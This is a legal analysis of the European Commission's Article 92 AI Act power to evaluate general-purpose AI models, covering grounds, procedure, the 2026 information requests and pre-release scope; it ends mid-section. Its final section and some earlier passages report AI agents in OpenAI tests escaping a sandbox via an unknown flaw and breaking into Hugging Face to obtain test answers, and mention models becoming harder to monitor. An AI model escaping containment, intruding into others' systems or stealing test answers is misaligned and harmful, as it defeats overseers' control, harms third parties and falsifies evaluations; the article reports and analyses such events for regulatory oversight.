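# The European Commission's power to evaluate general-purpose AI models under Article 92 of the AI Act

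## What Article 92 says and where it fits in the AI Act

Article 92 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models. The Commission can use its own staff or appoint outside experts to run the tests, and it can require the company behind the model to give them access to it. The power has applied since 2 August 2026. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 sets the detailed rules for using it.

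Most of the AI Act, which dates from June 2024, concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. A separate part, Chapter V, concerns the models these systems are built on. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), gives OpenAI's GPT‑5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. One such model can be used in thousands of systems. Article 92 gives the Commission the power to evaluate these models.

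### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Point 63 of *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the model reaches the market. Because generality is hard to measure, the Commission's guidelines add a rule of thumb. According to the Commission's page on the obligations for general-purpose AI models, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, individual additions and multiplications).

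Some of these models also count as models with systemic risk. The Act ties that risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On this wording, a model could have high-impact capabilities one year and lack them two years later without having changed, because the most advanced models had improved. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain.

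The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure used to identify general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk. In an older Q&A that relied on 2024 figures from the research group Epoch AI, the Commission estimated that a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies developed such models. The Commission is now reviewing the threshold.

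The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the first two duties, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a website on the Act. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

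Much of what the Commission learns through these duties comes from documents that the provider wrote. Article 92 lets the Commission check those documents against the model itself.

### One supervisor, two names

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Commission supervises general-purpose models. It has "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V" (*Article 88*, as reproduced on the legal website RGPD), and a national authority that needs action on a model has to ask the Commission to take it. The preamble gives the reason as making the best use of "centralised Union expertise" (*Recital 162*, as reprinted by the German consultancy DATUREX).

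Article 88 also obliges the Commission to entrust this work to its AI Office, which is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence. Article 3(47) defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and requires every reference to it in the Act to be read as a reference to the Commission. Article 92 therefore gives both tasks to the same institution, although it names the AI Office for conducting evaluations (paragraph 1) and the Commission for requesting access (paragraph 3).

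In Articles 91 to 93, the drafters seem to have used "AI Office" for technical work and conversation (running an evaluation, holding a dialogue) and "Commission" for formal acts (requesting access, appointing experts, making rules). The choice of name has no legal effect. The Commission issues any order to give access to a model, and a provider that objects to the order sues the Commission.

### The seven paragraphs

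The European Commission's *Article 92*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, is short. In plain words:

1. The AI Office may evaluate a model, after consulting the European AI Board, on which each Member State has one representative. It may do so to check whether the provider complies with the Act, where an information request has not produced enough, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a formal warning (a "qualified alert") from the scientific panel.
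2. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. They may come from the scientific panel, but need not.
3. The Commission may request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another; it is how most business customers use a model.
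4. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and its reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for failing to give access.
5. The provider or its representative must comply. For a company, the duty falls on the people who have authority to represent it.
6. The Commission must adopt implementing acts with the detailed arrangements for evaluations, including how it involves and selects experts.
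7. Before requesting access, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing, its safeguards and its other measures against systemic risk.

The scientific panel has 60 members, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a copy of the Commission's press release on the Dutch website 1848. The AI Office has to consult the Board, but the paragraph doesn't give the Board a veto.

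Paragraph 3 matters most. Its phrase "further appropriate technical means" could cover a little or a great deal, and the Act's only example is source code, the human-readable instructions of a program. The Implementing Regulation gives a list that includes model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Paragraph 7 comes last but describes a step that would happen early, a conversation with the provider before the request arrives. This step is optional, so the provider has no right to it.

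Paragraph 5 appears to contain a drafting slip. Its first sentence requires the provider to supply "the information requested", but the next refers to "the access requested". The first phrase also appears in the parallel paragraph of Article 91, which deals with requests for documents, and the drafters probably copied it from there. A provider would struggle to argue from this wording that it owes the Commission only information, since paragraph 4 mentions fines specifically for failing to give access.

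Other differences between the two articles look deliberate. The Commission must state its purpose under either article, but it must also give reasons when it requests access under Article 92. Article 91 allows lawyers to supply information for their clients, and Article 92 has no equivalent provision for access. Both differences make sense if giving access to a model is a more serious matter than supplying information.

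### From questions to fines

On its help site for the Act, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice. The AI Office has held these exchanges with providers since 2025, and it may turn to its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

The Commission's formal powers start with information requests under Article 91. These cover the documentation that providers must already keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The next step is evaluating the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, the Commission may then request that the provider comply with its obligations, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

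The text fixes the order of these powers at only two points. The Commission must find the information from Article 91 insufficient before it can evaluate a model for compliance. And before it can request mitigation of a systemic risk, it must have carried out an Article 92 evaluation that gave rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 attaches no such condition to withdrawal or recall. On the wording alone, the Commission could ask a provider to withdraw a model it had never evaluated, if this was "necessary and appropriate", but would have to evaluate the model before asking the provider to add a safeguard against systemic risk. This is an odd result, and a provider facing a recall without an evaluation would surely point it out.

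The Commission can fine a provider for refusing access, even before the evaluation ends. In Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission also clarified that it may use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings that could end in a fine, so an evaluation does not imply that the provider is accused of an infringement.

### Tests that are not Article 92 evaluations

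Most evaluations of AI models have nothing to do with Article 92. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to "perform model evaluation" using state-of-the-art protocols. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider runs these tests itself and documents the results.

Providers often use an external evaluator, an outside firm or institute that tests the model to help the provider meet its own duties. The evaluator's access depends on its agreement with the provider. An independent expert under Article 92(2) works on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission's order determines the expert's access. The same organisation could do both jobs at different times, which is why the rules on independence cover an expert's recent contracts.

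Providers can also give access voluntarily, by choosing to let a government institute or a university test a model. Voluntary access is harder to distinguish from an Article 92 evaluation when the provider gives it to the AI Office itself. Suppose that during a technical compliance dialogue a company gives the AI Office's staff an API key and they test the model for a month. The testers and the tests might be the same as in an Article 92 evaluation, but this is not one if the AI Office has neither consulted the Board nor made a request under paragraph 4. The company could end the arrangement without risking the fine for refusing access, although it would still have a general duty under Article 53(3) to cooperate with the Commission. The Commission presumably could not use the month's results as the evaluation that Article 93 requires before a request for mitigation.

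Under paragraph 3, the Commission "may" request access to a model, but it does not have to do so to evaluate one. If a provider has published its model's weights for anyone to download, the AI Office can consult the Board, then download the weights and begin the evaluation.

### Dates

The AI Act is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts began to apply at different times. The Act's final article, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, sets a general start date of 2 August 2026 and lists exceptions. Chapter V, which contains the providers' duties, is one of the exceptions and started to apply on 2 August 2025. Article 92 is in Chapter IX, which is not an exception, so it applies from 2 August 2026. The drafters also excluded Article 101, on fines for these providers, from the early start they gave the other penalties. For a year, therefore,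 providers had duties but the Commission could neither order access nor impose a fine. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Implementing Regulation, which contains the detailed rules that paragraph 6 requires the Commission to make, entered into force eight days after the Commission gained the power to evaluate models. The Commission opened a draft for comment from 12 March to 9 April 2026, adopted the final text on 20 July and published it on 21 July. It entered into force on the twentieth day after publication, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives as 10 August. The rules cover evaluations, including access and the choice of experts, and the proceedings that may lead to a fine.

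In the same weeks, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act itself. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and changed dozens of other provisions from 27 July 2026. It did not change Article 92. Its list of amendments goes straight from Article 77 to Article 95, and the Commission's consolidated text, which marks new and amended passages, marks none in Article 92. Articles 91, 93 and 101 are also unchanged.

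The Omnibus gave the AI Office new powers over certain AI systems, chiefly those whose provider also developed the underlying model. Under the new Article 75a, its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Because these powers concern systems, a company that offers both a model and a chatbot built on it may face an inspection over the chatbot, but Article 92 gives the Commission no right to enter the company's premises over the model.

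## When the Commission may start an evaluation

The Commission may evaluate a model only if one of the two grounds in Article 92(1) applies. Under point (a), it may evaluate any general-purpose model to assess compliance, but only where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Point (b) allows it to investigate systemic risks, and covers only models with systemic risk.

Point (b) mentions investigations "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, so an alert is one good reason to investigate but not a condition. An incident report or a worrying university paper could be another reason. In the wording that the European Commission publishes, point (b) also does not mention Article 91. The Commission could therefore evaluate a model with systemic risk without an alert and without first sending the provider any questions.

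This makes sense given the purpose of each ground. Documents will often settle whether a provider kept proper records or adopted a copyright policy. But whether a model can help an amateur break into a hospital's network depends on the model itself, and a provider may have done everything the Act requires and still not know.

The grounds overlap, though. Suppose the AI Office doubts that a provider tested its model properly for hacking skills. This concerns both compliance, because Article 55 requires state-of-the-art testing, and systemic risk. The Commission would have to ask for the test records before evaluating the model on the compliance ground, but not on the systemic-risk ground. A provider might complain that this makes the condition in point (a) optional, which would be mostly true for the few companies with the most advanced models.

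The Commission's choice of ground is limited because a request for access must state its purpose and reasons. Some duties, such as giving documentation to the firms that build on a model, have little to do with systemic risk. If the Commission cited systemic risk and then used the evaluation to check that documentation, the provider could fairly call the stated purpose a pretext. For models without systemic risk, the Commission has no choice of ground and can start an evaluation only if the information gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient".

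### What makes information insufficient

Neither the Act nor the Commission's Implementing Regulation defines "insufficient". Under point (a), the purpose of an evaluation is to assess compliance, so the sensible test is whether the Commission has enough information to decide if the provider is meeting a particular duty. A provider could therefore answer every question and still give insufficient information, or give enough while leaving some questions unanswered.

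The information must also have been gathered under Article 91. If a company publishes a safety report or voluntarily sends the AI Office documents, and the AI Office finds them inadequate, the condition is not met and the Commission still has to make a formal request. It is less clear whether the condition covers information from the optional structured dialogue that Article 91 provides for before a request. The Commission could argue that it gathered this information "pursuant to Article 91" as well, and the wording just about allows that reading. But if the dialogue left questions open, a court would probably want to know why the Commission didn't put them in writing.

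If a provider misses the deadline for answering an information request, the Commission has no information, which is plainly insufficient, but lateness alone is still a weak basis for an evaluation. If the full answer arrives late but before the Commission has ordered access, the Commission has to read it before calling it insufficient. Providers can also ask for more time under the Implementing Regulation, as long as they do so before the deadline and give reasons. A file that the Commission cannot open counts as not received, but the Commission must tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem, so a corrupted upload would not justify an evaluation.

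The Commission can probably start an evaluation if a provider refuses outright to answer. The provider could argue that the Commission has "gathered" no information that could be insufficient, but a court is very unlikely to accept a reading that lets providers block evaluations by staying silent. However, an evaluation may not help after a refusal. If a provider won't say why it has not published a summary of its training content, for example, the Commission can already see that the summary is missing. Testing the model would add little, and a fine would be the more obvious response.

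The hardest case is a complete answer that nobody outside the company can verify. For example, a provider might report, with full tables, that its model refused 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack. The Commission has no reason to think this is false but cannot verify it. The provider will argue that the information is sufficient because it has answered every question, and that the Commission needs a concrete reason for doubt. The Commission will reply that, on this view, it could never test a model whose provider reports well.

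A complete but unverified answer should sometimes count as insufficient under point (a), but not always. If unverified answers were always insufficient, the condition would be empty, since no document proves its own accuracy. But if a complete answer were always enough, the provider would decide whether the Commission could evaluate. On the better reading, the Commission should have to say which claim it needs to check, which duty depends on that claim, and why further documents, such as raw test logs, would not settle the matter. This explanation fits naturally under the Commission's duty to give reasons.

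*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify claims such as test results and the amount of computing power used. The AI Office could check test results by running the tests again. It could hardly check computing power by querying the finished model, since the amount used in training is recorded in logs and invoices. An answer the Office cannot verify therefore justifies an evaluation if testing the model would help, and a request for better records if it would not.

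An incident may also contradict a provider's answer. For example, a provider might state that its test environment has no route to the internet, and a month later its model is found on another company's servers. The Commission can then say that the information it gathered is wrong and so a poor basis for an assessment, which is probably the strongest case for calling an answer insufficient. But the incident may show only that someone configured a network badly, and the Commission would learn more about that from the provider's engineers and records. An evaluation would instead help establish whether the model looks for ways out of its test environment when it has the chance.

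The information may also be insufficient because the Commission asked vague questions. In that case, the provider can fairly reply that it would have answered clearer ones. The Act does not require a second request before an evaluation. But an evaluation burdens the provider more than a request for information does, so it would be harder to justify if the Commission had skipped an easy follow-up.

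### How the scientific panel issues an alert

The only trigger specified for the systemic-risk ground is a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Under Article 90, the panel may issue one where it has "reason to suspect" that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. Suspicion is a low standard, but the panel must give its reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a point of contact at the provider. It may also add information it gathered on its own initiative.

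The voting rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which set up the panel. Members may start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office. To issue it, they need a simple majority of all members, or 31 of the 60, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The panel may add more specific procedures in its own rules, which must also cover voting by silence, where a proposal passes unless members object in time. If the panel could use that method for alerts, 31 would be much easier to reach.

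The threshold is lower if the panel only wants information. One third of the members, or 20, can authorise a rapporteur (the member in charge of a task) to ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The rapporteur must show that the task can't go ahead without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office may refuse.

The AI Office may also decline to act on an alert, so 31 experts can force it to make a decision but not to evaluate a model. Once it has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to use the powers in Articles 91 to 93, and it closes the alert if it decides against using them. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel has supplied it. If the AI Office does act, a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise the Commission on the measures.

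The scientific panel can issue an alert about a model that has not been classified as posing systemic risk, because Article 90 refers to "a general-purpose AI model" without further qualification. To evaluate such a model, the Commission would probably have to either designate it first as one with systemic risk, or send an information request and use the compliance ground. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) also describes designation as a possible result of an alert. Article 90 adds that the Commission may use "the powers laid down in this Section" to assess the matter, which could be read as a third ground for an evaluation. That reading goes too far, because it would also free the Commission from the conditions attached to every other power in the section, including the serious concern that Article 93 requires before a request for mitigation.

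Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on these alerts in the year before its own powers began in August 2026. But it appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months of that year-long period.

### Consulting the Board

The Commission must consult the Board before every evaluation, whichever ground it relies on, because the words "after consulting the Board" come before points (a) and (b) in Article 92(1). If the evaluation follows an alert, Article 90 also requires the Commission to have "informed" the Board before it uses its powers. Consulting goes further than telling the Board what is about to happen, because the Commission must ask for the Board's view while the decision is still open and give it enough information to form one. The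 AI Office could presumably inform and consult the Board in one letter.

The Act sets no deadline, form or majority for the Board's opinion. The Board has no veto, but EU courts can annul a decision if an institution skipped a consultation that the law required. A provider's lawyers would therefore check early on whether and when the Commission consulted the Board.

Article 92 doesn't require the AI Office to consult the Board at a meeting, so a written consultation with a short deadline should be enough. Waiting for a meeting might delay the evaluation of an urgent risk by more than three months. The Board held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026 (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026) and, according to Uuk, expects to meet next in early March 2027. The Act also doesn't require a second consultation on the access decision, so the AI Office could consult the Board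 on the evaluation as a whole and settle the details of access later.

### Should dialogue come first, and access last?

BSA, a trade association of software companies, argues that the structured dialogue before a request for access should be compulsory.

There are good practical reasons to talk to the provider before requesting access. An access decision has to specify the technical means, tools and components the provider will use to give access, and it may set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. Officials who have never seen the provider's infrastructure could easily ask for something that doesn't exist, or for something far more sensitive than they need. A short meeting with the provider's engineers might prevent a dispute that would otherwise take months. It might also show that the provider has already run the test the AI Office has in mind and can share the results.

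Still, the wording of Article 92(7) goes against BSA's position. The AI Office "may" initiate a dialogue, and the Commission could hardly have used an implementing act to turn that into a right for providers. The Implementing Regulation contains no such right. There are also good reasons to keep the dialogue optional. A provider that knows what the AI Office wants to test has time to train the model for the test. A provider could also delay an evaluation by drawing out a compulsory dialogue, unless the rules set a time limit.

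Without a dialogue, the provider can still ask for a longer deadline, and the Commission must consider the interests of everyone concerned when it sets a deadline. This is less than BSA wants, because the provider can ask only after the Commission has decided what to request. The most sensible practice would be to hold a short dialogue as a rule and skip it where surprise or speed matters, which the present text allows the AI Office to do.

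A provider that asks for a structured dialogue may also prolong its exposure to a fine by several years. Under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and inviting the provider to a dialogue restarts that period. The overall limit is ten years, not counting any time when a court case is pending.

CCIA, an association whose members include several of the largest technology companies, wants access to a model to be a last resort. The compliance ground goes some way towards this, because it puts documents before testing. The general principle of proportionality helps too. EU institutions may not impose a heavier burden where a lighter one would do equally well, so if a document would answer the question, the Commission should ask for the document. (How far the same principle limits the depth of access is a separate dispute.)

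But calling access a "last resort" suggests that the Commission must have tried everything else first, and point (b) has no such requirement. Where the drafters wanted one step to follow another, they said so, as in point (a). Documents are also not as good as access for finding out how a model behaves. And access isn't the harshest measure available, because the Commission can keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure, on a prima facie finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. If access came last, the Commission would have to consider blocking a model before examining it, although most providers would surely prefer an evaluation.

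### The information requests of 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August 2026, when it sent questions to companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, describes two sets of requests. One went to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission asked them how they keep people, or an AI, from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies. The Commission chose firms that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions.

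Virkkunen would not name the recipients, but she said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that by mid-September the Commission had still not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. If a provider has not received one because it is on good informal terms with the AI Office, the Commission cannot yet evaluate it for compliance, however many documents it has volunteered.

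According to Euractiv, if one of the companies that received a request does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Article 91 mentions only one request, which must already state the possible fines, so sending a second before imposing a fine would be an extra step that the Act does not require. The Commission would not need to send a second request before starting an evaluation, because a failure to answer the first already leaves it with insufficient information.

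By then models from OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about losing control of models. According to the European Commission, the meeting's subjects also included whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The same day, dpa-AFX's news report *KI-Angriffe* (2026) said that the Commission had demanded information from both companies.

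Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) on 14 October. According to a summary of that article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent the requests after judging the documents that the two companies had disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. Point (a) also uses the word "insufficient", but the companies had not supplied these documents under Article 91, so the finding justified only an information request. The process that could lead to an evaluation on the compliance ground began with that request. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), some lawyers also doubt that the Act covers incidents during testing.

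In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk relays a report that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. On 25 November it disclosed in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* that the panel had contributed questions to its requests since the October meeting. The questions it listed there closely match those in the November report, and monitoring had been on the panel's October agenda, so much of the second round most likely came from the panel.

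From public information, the panel's input appears to have been advice. The Commission did not say that a third of the members had formally asked for a request, and it did not mention a qualified alert. The panel may have seen no need for an alert, since alerts are useful for getting the AI Office to look at an issue and it was already looking at this one.

The second round of questions suggests that the first answers left gaps, which would help the Commission show that its information was insufficient. But by asking again, the Commission also implied that written answers might still be enough. If it had ordered an evaluation for compliance before the new replies arrived, both companies would have cited its letter as grounds to object.

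### What remains before an evaluation

In early December the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was still assessing their replies, a spokesperson told Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The steps at that point were as follows.

| Step | Compliance ground | Systemic-risk ground | OpenAI and Anthropic, early December 2026 |
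|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | Required | Not required | Sent |
| Finding that the information is insufficient | Required | Not required | Replies under assessment |
| Qualified alert | Not required | Not required | None announced |
| Consulting the Board | Required | Required | None announced |
| Structured dialogue | Optional | Optional | None announced |
| Access decision | Required if the provider must give access | Required if the provider must give access | None announced |

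The Commission has few conditions to meet before evaluating a model for systemic risk. The leading models of both companies almost certainly count as models with systemic risk, so the Commission could consult the Board and order access without finishing its assessment of the replies. It could have done so in August. It probably started with questions because much of what it wants to know concerns past events and changes in company practice, which no test of a model would reveal. The open letter's signatories want it to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

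The Commission may instead open formal proceedings, which can end in a fine, without first evaluating a model. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources expected such proceedings against both companies in December or January. Opening them would not start an evaluation, and the Commission would still have to consult the Board before starting one.

The tests that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was running in September 2026 do not appear to have been an Article 92 evaluation. Cornelißen reports that ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But ENISA is not the AI Office, and nobody has reported that the Commission appointed it as an independent expert or ordered the companies to give it access. The spokesperson's statement in December also suggests that the arrangement was voluntary.

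No Article 92 evaluation or access decision had become public by early December 2026. The spokesperson's remarks nearly rule out an evaluation of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The evidence that no other provider's models were being evaluated is weaker, because neither Article 92 nor the Implementing Regulation requires the Commission to announce an evaluation or publish an access decision.

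## Which models and versions can be evaluated

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate "the general-purpose AI model concerned", a phrase that neither the AI Act nor the Implementing Regulation explains. This gap hardly matters for a model that anyone in Europe can already use, but it matters a great deal for one that a company is still testing or never intends to sell. At least one such unreleased model was behind the incidents of summer 2026.

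### Where one model ends and the next begins

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives it its general abilities. Any later work on it by the provider or its contractors, before or after release, produces another stage of that model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, concludes that the original provider's later work never creates a new model. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement on them.

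On this view, one access decision can cover every version that a provider has made from a single pre-training run, whatever names it sells them under. The names may not show which versions share a run. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that OpenAI had published a summary of training data for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers could not tell whether Sol was built on Luna. They treated the two as separate models, partly because both are large and pose systemic risk. Under the guidelines, however, they are one model if they came from the same pre-training run, regardless of size or risk. An official who doesn't know whether they did can name both in the decision.

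Distillation, in which a company trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is a harder case. The guidelines list it among the techniques that make it difficult to tell models apart, but don't specify whether the two count as one model. Suppose a company sells the small model and keeps the large one to itself. If the small model had its own pre-training run, the guidelines' wording suggests that they are separate models, in which case evaluating the small one would give the Commission no right to evaluate the large one.

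### Placing a model on the market

A provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. It makes a model available by supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether free or for payment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Digital Omnibus left these definitions, in points 9 and 10 of Article 3, unchanged. The Act's preamble lists APIs, downloads, software libraries and physical copies as ways to place a model on the market.

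The definitions set no minimum number of customers. A company that sells early access to a dozen European banks has placed its model on the market, even if the public release is six months away. Selling the same access only to American banks does not count as placing it on the market. Lending the model to an external evaluator probably does not count either, since the company is having the model tested rather than supplying a product.

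### The argument that unreleased models are out of reach

The argument against evaluating unreleased models has five premises, all from the text of the Act:

1. The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market (Article 2(1)(a)). For AI systems it also applies to "putting into service", which includes a company's own use, but it has no such rule for models.
2. A company is a provider only if it places the model on the market (Article 3(3)). Until then, the Commission has nobody to address an access decision to.
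3. The definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before release (Article 3(63)).
4. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on a model before release (Article 2(8)).
5. The Act does not apply to models that a company has developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development (Article 2(6)).

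If these premises hold, a model in a test lab is not legally a general-purpose AI model, its developer is not yet a provider, and the Act does not apply to the tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes this view, and told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank Centre for European Policy, Küsters reaches a similar conclusion based on Article 2(8) and his reading that the duty to report incidents covers only marketed models.

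The research exclusions are the weaker part of the argument, although they get most of the attention. Article 2(6) requires research to be the *sole* purpose. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, points out that companies may also use unreleased models in their personnel or legal departments, and a model that sorts job applications is not used solely for research. Article 2(8) excludes activities rather than models, so it would not cover everyday office work done with a finished model. It also makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which stays within the Act.

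Even if no exclusion applies, the Act covers a model only if the provider has placed it on the market. This is the industry's best argument, and anyone who wants the Commission to evaluate unreleased models has to answer it.

### The argument that they are within reach

Article 52 of the Act imposes a duty on providers before a model exists. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for presumed high-impact capabilities. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the computing power they will use before the large pre-training run starts, and notify the Commission then if the estimate is high enough. If a company became a provider only at launch, nobody would have this duty when the notification was due. The word "provider" must therefore include at least companies preparing a model for the EU market.

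Article 55 supports the same conclusion, because the preamble refers to assessing and mitigating systemic risks along the model's entire lifecycle. The guidelines start that lifecycle at pre-training, so the Commission concludes that the duties start there too. This makes practical sense, because a company that discovers only after launch that its model can write working cyberattacks has discovered it too late, and because thieves can steal a model's weights before release.

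Recital 97 could allow the Commission to evaluate some models that a company uses only internally. The recital treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself in the EU. A company that turns an unreleased model into a coding assistant for its engineers in Paris would then have placed the model on the market without selling anything. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and people's rights are not affected. A company whose unreleased model writes much of the code for its public products would have difficulty meeting the first condition.

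This route has two limits. A recital helps courts interpret a law's articles but cannot override them, and Article 2(1)(a) deliberately distinguishes between systems and models. The use must also take place in the EU, so the Commission cannot rely on recital 97 if only staff in San Francisco use the coding assistant.

The Implementing Regulation doesn't settle whether the European Commission can evaluate models before launch. It allows interim measures that include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". This could mean blocking a launch, but it could equally mean stopping further sales, because making a model available also covers each later supply. In any case, an implementing regulation can't widen the Act.

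These arguments are strongest for a new version of a model already on the market, which counts as the same model under the guidelines. They also support fairly strongly the claim that a company has duties while it prepares a new model for release in Europe. For a model that a company will never release, recital 97 is nearly the only support.

Even if a provider has duties before launch, the Commission may not be able to enforce them until launch. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) mentions a middle view, under which a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, but enforcement must wait for the launch. The Commission could not evaluate the model before release, but from the day of release it could evaluate the model and examine what the provider had done during development. This view fits the text better than either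 extreme because it gives effect to both Article 52 and the words "placing on the market".

The Commission's own statements come close to this. In September 2026 it told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. In October an official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but made an exception for models that escape. Bot Mutiny also relays these remarks.

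Press reports have gone further. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), published the day after the powers began to apply, states in its summary: "The Commission can evaluate models before release". Article 92 does not say this explicitly. The claim is probably right for an unreleased version of a model already on the EU market. For an entirely new model, lawyers dispute whether the Commission has this power, and the Commission's official has since said it will not evaluate such models before release.

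Pistillo treats whether internal use is covered as an open question. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing. Gori attributes this to the Act being product legislation, built around the moment when a product enters the market.

### The summer 2026 incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agent had come from its own tests. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the incident. OpenAI was measuring how well two models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the safety filters that block such activity in its products and confined the models to a sandbox, a sealed computing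 environment without internet access. Agents running on the models found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped the sandbox, and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test answers.

The two models have to be treated separately. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was IM1, an internal model that drove most of the attack and that OpenAI said it did not intend to release.

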